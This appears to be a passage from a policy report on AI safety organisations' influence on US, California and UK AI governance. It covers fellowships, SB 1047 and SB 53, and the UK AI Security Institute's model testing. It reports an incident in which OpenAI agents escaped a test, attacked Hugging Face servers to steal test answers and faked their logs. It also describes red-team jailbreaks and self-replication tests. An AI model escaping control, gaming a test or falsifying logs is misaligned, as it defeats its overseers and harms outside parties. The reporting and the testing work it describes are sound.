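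Horizon's published profiles of two other fellows give better evidence of what they worked on. One, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did work "supporting export controls". The other, at the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, studied whether such controls could reduce risks from combining AI with biology. Both received offers to continue working in government. The profiles confirm that fellows work on subjects Horizon's donors care about, but not that any decision depended on their work.

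### The dispute over donor-funded staff

Bordelon's October 2023 article started the public argument. It reported that Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was preparing a licensing plan for AI companies, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

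Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on White House AI policy, told Bordelon that Congress might act on AI only once before losing interest. If fellows persuaded congressional offices to use that chance on possible future catastrophes, Congress would neglect bias and privacy. This kind of influence is hard to find in drafts, because it affects what legislators choose to work on before anyone writes a bill. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, also objected that licensing would favour the few companies able to comply.

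Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called Horizon's placements a conflict of interest and argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and the Open Philanthropy officer in charge of AI policy grants sat on Anthropic's board. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from.

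Cruz took up the complaint in July 2024 in letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. The White House had announced that agencies had finished all the tasks due within 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz suspected that staff on outside payrolls had done the rest of the work, and pointed out that agencies don't have to report secondments to the government's central personnel office.

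The question was fair, but the numbers did not support the suspicion. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter to the science foundation itself mentions a simpler possibility, that agencies gave extra work to existing employees. It also notes that the foundation wanted money to help support 1,630 seconded posts, so borrowing staff was routine there. Cruz also called Open Philanthropy the AI companies' "charitable arm", though it was a foundation whose founder had invested in one of them. In September he asked Matheny for the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order.

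Horizon and the host offices replied that fellows do not answer to donors. Heinrich's office said senior aides always supervised its fellow. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, but said the senator made his own decisions.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said the institute does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 saying the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity. The Washington Examiner reported that some fellows have since published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing burdensome regulation.

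Horizon's broader defence is that government lacks people who understand the technology. Zwetsloot said that offices would ideally have their own permanent experts, partly to keep corporate lobbyists from overpowering them. Founders Pledge notes that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government, and quotes Cruz saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI.

These replies deal well with the charge that donors give fellows orders, but less well with the charge that donors choose which subjects get free experts. An office short of staff can get a Horizon fellow for AI or biotechnology but not for housing. Offices can refuse, but few will turn down a free specialist, and over several years the choice of subjects will affect what they work on.

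The accusation of a financial motive is weaker. According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz promised in 2023 to put any profits from Anthropic into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred a stake reportedly worth about $500 million to his charity. That removed his personal gain, although the charity still has more to give away if Anthropic prospers. Skaggs's proposal would cost little and would let every office keep its fellow.

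RAND's own staff had similar worries. At an all-staff meeting in October 2023, an employee said that the link to Open Philanthropy, which gave RAND more than $15 million that year, could damage RAND's reputation for rigour and objectivity. RAND said its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings.

### After the order

In April 2024 two RAND researchers wrote that a new president could overturn the order, and advised Congress to consider more permanent legislation. Cruz quoted the warning in his letter to Matheny. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, within days of returning to office and less than fifteen months after it was signed. The 2022 chip controls survived the change of president, but they had support from China hawks in both parties, while the AI order had become a partisan issue.

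The legal duty to report large training runs ended with the order. By November that year, CNAS (2025) was describing AI companies' information sharing with the federal government as voluntary. The Commerce Department's testing centre continued under a new name. In 2026 the Trump administration began reviving government review of powerful models before release, a Biden-era idea that its officials had mocked, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. RAND's earlier work is unlikely to explain this revival, since the models had become far more capable in the meantime.

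By then critics had also begun to attack the people behind the earlier policy. In late 2024 Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations, including Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as foreign agents (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*). In September 2025 a former Pentagon official told Fox News that Matheny had set out to "infiltrate" government and think tanks with people who shared his fears about AI. RAND replied that Matheny wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service and valued a wide range of views.

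Two months later Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruists (Roytburg, 2025). Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving the same month.

The attacks made association with effective altruism more damaging, but they do not seem to have closed the route into government. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $2.5 million, partly for a technology policy training programme (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025)). In summer 2026 Horizon recruited for a second fellowship, which Opportunity Desk describes as a way to place experienced specialists in executive-branch offices working on AI security as soon as possible.

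## California's AI safety laws: advocacy groups that sponsored bills

RAND and Horizon worked mainly with the federal government. Other AI safety organisations helped write two California bills to regulate the leading AI companies, most of which have their headquarters in the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

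### What a sponsor does

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that asked for the bill or backed it from the start. The legislator who introduces the bill, who would be called its sponsor in Congress, is its author. A sponsor typically helps draft the text, finds witnesses for committee hearings, collects letters of support and negotiates amendments with the author's office. The author decides which changes to accept.

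Advocacy groups sponsor bills publicly and routinely. Legislative staff name the sponsors in their analysis of a bill, and the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of SB 53 lists them under "source". Unions and trade groups sponsor bills too. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a bill, sponsored by the state's labour federation, to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The business group CalChamber led the opposition, and Newsom signed the bill on the last possible day.

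A sponsor therefore has inside access to the office of the bill's author, and hears about proposed amendments while it can still argue over them. It doesn't have this access to the governor, who doesn't have to tell anyone in advance what he will sign.

### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is the lobbying arm of a research non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks; Encode Justice, a youth-led group campaigning on AI; and Economic Security California Action. The last was more worried about corporate power, and its director, Teri Olle, wanted to "hold Big Tech accountable for their outsized influence and unchecked power", according to Wiener's office.

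The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. President Biden's October 2023 executive order had used the same number of operations as its reporting threshold. The bill required developers, before training such a model, to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it.

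The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks, or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight; and other harms of similar severity. The developer would have needed an independent audit every year from 2026, and the attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules.

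Wiener had already softened the bill by then. According to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025), the first version required a developer to determine that a model "lacks hazardous capabilities", which is very hard to prove. The final version required reasonable care instead. According to Bustamante, Wiener also dropped a proposed state Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury in August, after advice from industry.

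These changes did not satisfy the main opponents. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, and *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an "intense lobbying campaign" by the tech industry. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. But Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said the bill took "a very sensible approach", and fellow researcher Yoshua Bengio published an article supporting it.

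Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins. Bustamante records votes of 32 to 1 in the Senate in May and 48 to 16 in the Assembly on 28 August. The Senate then approved the amended version by 30 to 9.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that California might have to act alone. He objected mainly that the bill used a model's size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the public could get "a false sense of security". He also objected that strict standards would apply to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one was using it in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI.

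The point about small models was fair. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed, so the bill could not have covered a model below that cost, however dangerous.

### The governor's experts and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help the state write "workable guardrails" (TechRepublic, *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*). In a draft the following March, the group asked lawmakers to consider making companies disclose risks, having third parties evaluate models, and protecting whistleblowers (Ramirez, 2025, *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation*).

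The final report came out in June 2025. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the experts agreed with Newsom that size alone was a poor basis for regulation. But they thought outside evaluation was especially important because developers do not always volunteer information about their security and testing.

In 2024 the sponsors had to guess what Newsom would accept. In 2025 they had a report on what his own advisers thought reasonable, and a draft was available six months before he had to decide on SB 53. Wiener had introduced the bill early that year, saying he was "closely monitoring" the group's work, and in July he expanded it to follow the report. The policy-tracking firm MultiState suggested in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* that the report may have given Wiener "the green light".

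Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action sponsored the new bill too, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a co-sponsor. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for the Action Fund, later became Encode's general counsel and brought some of that experience with him.

An Assembly committee strengthened SB 53 in July with more of the experts' recommendations, but later amendments weakened it. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Developers would also have to report some kinds of incident only if the incident caused harm.

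The table compares the bill Newsom vetoed with the law he signed.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish, with redactions | Write, follow and publish |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
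| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Incidents that raise the risk of critical harm | A shorter list, mostly of incidents that cause harm |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Covered by the general safety duties | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months |
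| Cloud providers | Check customers buying enough computing to train a covered model | No requirement |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Employees protected, contractors not |

The Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, before Wiener expanded it. The Assembly approved the expanded bill on 12 September with 59 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

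### Why Newsom signed the second bill

The governor's stated objection to SB 1047, that it missed small, specialised models, cannot explain why he signed SB 53, which also misses them. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and places most of its duties on companies with large revenues. The difference was that SB 53 required less of companies, with no compulsory audits, shutdown requirement or ban on releasing dangerous models. The California Legislature's own analysis called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

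The experts also mattered, but probably more for the political cover they provided than for their influence on the bill's content. SB 53 left out the outside evaluation they had recommended, which was one of the main requirements companies had fought in 2024. But their report let Newsom sign an AI safety law without appearing to reverse himself, because Wiener could present the law as the work of the governor's own group.

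The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) reports that Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet lobbied against SB 53, saying they preferred federal rules. Anthropic supported it, and a bill is easier to sign when a leading developer says it can comply. Some opponents had also softened. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill had thoughtful provisions, and that the "biggest danger" was the precedent for other states.

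There is little sign that public pressure was decisive in 2025. Large majorities of legislators had voted for both bills, and public alarm was strongest a year later. Federal inaction may have mattered more. In his signing statement, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The milder content was therefore probably necessary, and the report made it easier for Newsom to agree. The sponsors very likely made a difference to whether California had such a law in 2025. Newsom appointed the experts because he had just vetoed the sponsors' first bill, and Wiener based the second on the experts' report. The sponsors had less control over the content, and lost most of the provisions that would have let someone outside a company check its work. The public record does not show which parts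 they drafted and which parts Wiener's staff did.

### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first public accusation under it came within six weeks. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's published safety framework required special safeguards at that level, such as protections against a model deceiving its developers, and that the company had not put them in place.

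Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it needed those safeguards only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The dispute exposed a weakness in the law. SB 53 legally requires companies to follow their own safety plans, so enforcement can depend on the meaning of a document the company wrote and is free to revise. The penalty is also small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it, although the state can seek one for each violation.

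In a more serious case that summer, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and attacked the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official in the state's emergency services office, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and this one did not. Deceiving the developer can also count, and the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But Mission Local notes that the reporting rules apply to incidents outside an evaluation.

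Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He may well be right, because the bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" raise the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed that it did. The case for the missing audits is stronger, because SB 1047 would already have required OpenAI to have an independent auditor. OpenAI let outside investigators study the attack, but they had to agree not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

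When California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on older law. The state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance and is asking for $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December.

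The attacks led Newsom to revive much of what he had rejected. In September 2026 he signed two laws on independent AI auditors and ordered state agencies to study compulsory outside evaluation and a "kill switch". CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributed his change of position to growing public alarm.

Newsom again appointed experts, this time four, including Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University, and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. In November they recommended licensing auditors, letting the state order an emergency shutdown, and cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, but a new governor,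 Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them.

Public pressure seems to have mattered much more in 2026 than in 2025. When Newsom asked for remedies after the attacks, the sponsors' 2024 bill already contained tested wording for several of them.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws, and AI companies have often said they prefer one national standard to 50 different ones. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but 99 senators voted to remove it (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). An attempt to put preemption into that year's defence bill also failed.

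President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and by May the Commerce Department's review of which laws were onerous had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

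In its best-known case, the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado over a law on discrimination by AI systems. Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled. California's SB 53 has stayed in force unchanged. It may have been a less attractive target because it mostly requires large companies to publish plans and report accidents.

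In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft that would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. But its rules resembled SB 53's, requiring companies to publish a "frontier AI framework" and using the same $500 million revenue threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft also required independent audits every six months, which SB 53 had left out.

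New York and Illinois now have similar laws. While New York's RAISE Act, written by Assembly member Alex Bores, was awaiting the governor's signature, MultiState (2025) suggested that matching laws in two large states might be harder for the federal government to override.

The Obernolte–Trahan bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the bill a minimum standard, so that states could keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Under that version California could add the audits and shutdown powers its experts want, though Congress would still have to settle who decides whether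 a state's law is stricter.

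## The UK AI Security Institute: researchers inside government

Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation whose researchers test frontier models and report to ministers, but no law like California's SB 53. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models, but two years later its government had yet to deliver them, as oliritchie complained in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read parts of a letter from AISI to a committee of MPs, and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and a plan for an international agreement.

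### From a Downing Street meeting to a testing team

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. He later recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile republished by The Star, traces the institute to this meeting. Sunak announced the institute in November 2023 at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, co-founded the institute and now chairs it.

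By May 2026 the institute had about 100 employees, who had come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Its interim director at the time, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some call the job a "tour of duty", and Jason Matheny had recommended something similar to effective altruists in 2017.

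The government has put £360 million into the institute. Its annual budget is about eight times that of its US counterpart, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV.

The institute has no regulatory power, so it cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release. Companies also do not tell its researchers how they trained their leading models. ControlAI, which campaigns for rules on superintelligence, wrote in 2025 that the government had promised to put the institute on a statutory footing.

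Ministers also decide what the institute works on. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The department also announced a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. The institute has now served three prime ministers from two parties, while the American executive order of 2023 was revoked at the first change of president.

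### How findings reach ministers

Developers usually give the institute a model before releasing it, under voluntary agreements. Its researchers then set the model questions and tasks, let it act on its own in a simulated computer network, and try to break through its safeguards. They also study how much a model helps people. In one study, people without expertise wrote plans for a laboratory procedure to recover a virus. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

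The institute gives companies the results of tests on their own models. In spring 2026, its red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix such problems and then report back. The institute can therefore make a product somewhat safer without a ministerial decision.

The institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. It did not publish an overall analysis of its results until December 2025, two years after it began testing. By then it had studied more than 30 systems and found vulnerabilities in all of them.

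One of the report's main measures is the length of cyber task that a model can complete on its own in half of its attempts, where length is the time a human expert would need. This rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 the institute put the doubling time at under five months, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over two years, doubling every eight months makes the tasks 8 times longer, while doubling every five months makes them about 28 times longer.

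The institute also tests for abilities that a model would need to escape human control. Some of these tests measure whether models can copy themselves to other computers, and the success rate on them rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The researchers had seen no evidence of a model trying to do this spontaneously.

In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave these findings a more direct route to him by making Leung his AI adviser. She reported to him and to the technology secretary, and divided her time between Number 10 and the institute, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). Unlike most testers, Leung could probably find out what the prime minister was about to decide and ask colleagues for evidence before he decided. Her advice is not public, so it is impossible to say which decisions it changed.

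### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

The institute's best-known test was of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but decided not to release to the public. Anthropic said it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

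The institute found that Mythos was substantially more capable at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). One of its exercises that spring was a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. An attacker has to complete the steps in order, so the exercise is a harder test than a set of separate puzzles, but it cannot show how well a model would do against a company's real defences.

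Ministers used the institute's evaluation almost immediately. On 15 April Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, cited it in an open letter to business leaders, The Record reported. The letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), warned that AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems. Later that month Kendall said that the evaluation had attracted interest from other countries and that Britain would publish advice in July on testing models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

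The letter shows that ministers adopted the finding, but they would probably have warned businesses anyway. Anthropic had already called its own model dangerous, the governor of the Bank of England had spoken of systemic risk, and the head of the National Cyber Security Centre published a separate warning in the *Financial Times* at about the same time. The institute's contribution was to check Anthropic's claim quickly. A company can gain from making its product sound powerful, and the security technologist Bruce Schneier was among those who cautioned that early claims about Mythos might overstate the immediate threat. Without a testing team, ministers would have had to take Anthropic's word or wait. The letter imposed no obligations, so the test affected the government's advice to businesses more than its requirements.

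### The weekend before the hearing

Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, telephoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, on 28 November. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked them what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. He planned to speak to OpenAI's Sam Altman a few days later.

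The next day the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), warned Burnham in a four-page letter that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. They said the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. According to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, they also said there was no known way to guarantee that models always behave as their developers intend.

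Their conclusion was cautious. They believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

On Monday afternoon Burnham appeared for the first time before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the MPs who chair the other select committees. He read out key passages of the letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), including the directors' statement of uncertainty, and said AI was at a "tipping point". At his request, the government put the letter on its website at 3.24 that afternoon. In the evening it also published Burnham's two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

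Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, for leaders to sign at their summit that November. It would rest on four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
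- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and governments keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

Under the announcements, the institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami and offer its expertise to other countries. AI companies were asked to be transparent and offered independent testing, which they may decline. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, told IT Pro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

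### What persuaded Burnham?

The letter alone cannot have produced all this. Officials would have struggled to plan a Cabinet committee and a year of G20 diplomacy between Sunday and Monday afternoon. The extra £500 million that Burnham mentioned for AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils was already in the Budget. Downing Street said he had drawn on conversations with both the institute and company heads "over recent days", so he knew at least some of what the letter would say. It is not publicly known who asked for the letter. If Downing Street did, because it wanted something to quote at the hearing, the letter is good evidence of the institute's access but does little to show that the institute changed Burnham's mind.

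A cyberattack the previous week had also given Burnham a more immediate reason to talk about AI. It had forced some services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. Burnham told the committee that the attackers had used AI tools, and that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The attack explains the investigation he ordered, the review of every department's cyber defences and a planned amendment to a cybersecurity bill. But it was a case of people, not yet identified, misusing AI, so it does not explain why he spent so much of the hearing on AI that builds its own successors.

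Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis the day before the date on the letter, and they may well have raised that subject. But a prime minister who wants to persuade sceptical MPs has good reason to quote his own officials instead. In September Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, noted that some people dismissed the AI companies' warnings as marketing ahead of their share sales. The institute has no shares to sell, although its budget and status grow when ministers worry about AI.

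The influence of the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, is harder to separate from the institute's. Burnham gave him a seat at the Cabinet table, and admitted to the Liaison Committee that he "had to be persuaded" to do it. He said he was now "extremely relieved", because Narayan had raised everyone's understanding of AI far above its level a few months earlier. Narayan speaks for the government on the institute's testing, and probably passed on much of what its researchers had told him. If so, he was one of the ways their advice reached the Cabinet, as well as an influence on it himself.

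Public concern had been growing too. In early September two Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI might kill everyone, one of them while resigning, and Jones called for an international treaty on superintelligence. ControlAI was also lobbying MPs. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reported that Burnham, when questioned in the Commons that week, said only that AI posed "risks to our national security" but could also help keep the country safe. Twelve weeks later he warned of a tipping point and called for human control at every level of AI development.

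Burnham would probably have put AI on the G20 agenda and set up some sort of committee without the letter. The institute more likely influenced how he described the danger, and it may have helped make independent checking one of the four principles, since such checking is its main work. The government has not published any drafts of the principles that might confirm this.

It is too early to say whether the result will last. The compact is due in a year, and President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

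### Models the institute did not get

The institute can only advise on models it can test. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited set of partners on 1 September 2026 and did not give it to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cited the *Financial Times*. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

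Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said that "they're American companies" and that Washington wanted to secure its own systems first (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). By 25 September Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A warning had come in June, when the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from two other Anthropic models for less than three weeks (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

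In October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. He was confident that access would continue, but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

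A legal right to test models would help when a company simply preferred not to cooperate, but it might not have helped with Mythos 5.1. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, but Anthropic was not offering this one there. A company facing a conflict between a British law and a White House request would also probably side with its own government. The voluntary system also gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. De Zoete attributed the institute's access to "trusted relationships".

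An institute inside government can have access to ministers but little contact with the legislators who are supposed to hold those ministers to account. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute's staff for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute took almost two months to respond and then proposed a date when MPs would be away at party conferences.

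### Moving between government and Anthropic

In 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying job with Anthropic. He chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which invests public money in ambitious research, much of it involving AI, and at first intended to stay on. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask how the government would stop commercially valuable information from passing to Anthropic. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest".

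Clifford resigned from ARIA within a week. Liam Byrne then asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public posts and technology companies. Resigning ended the conflict between the two jobs, but Clifford still knows how the government makes decisions about AI and whom to call. Companies that hire former advisers as lobbyists are presumably paying in part for that knowledge.

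Sunak has also become a senior adviser to Anthropic. According to the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, officials who reviewed the appointment found no suggestion that he had taken any decision in office in expectation of the job. They described his dealings with the company as limited, with one recorded meeting, the May 2023 Downing Street discussion that led to the institute.

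Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, moved in the other direction. After joining the institute, he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, a tiny fraction of its value when it went public, so selling cost him a great deal of money.

Few people understand frontier models well enough to test them, and many of those people have worked for the companies that build the models or could do so later. The institute would be much weaker if the government refused to hire them. But a researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to judge its models leniently. The institute has reported safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude, and its published results show no sign of leniency, but outsiders cannot check the results it keeps private.

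## ControlAI and the Center for AI Policy: lobbying legislators from outside

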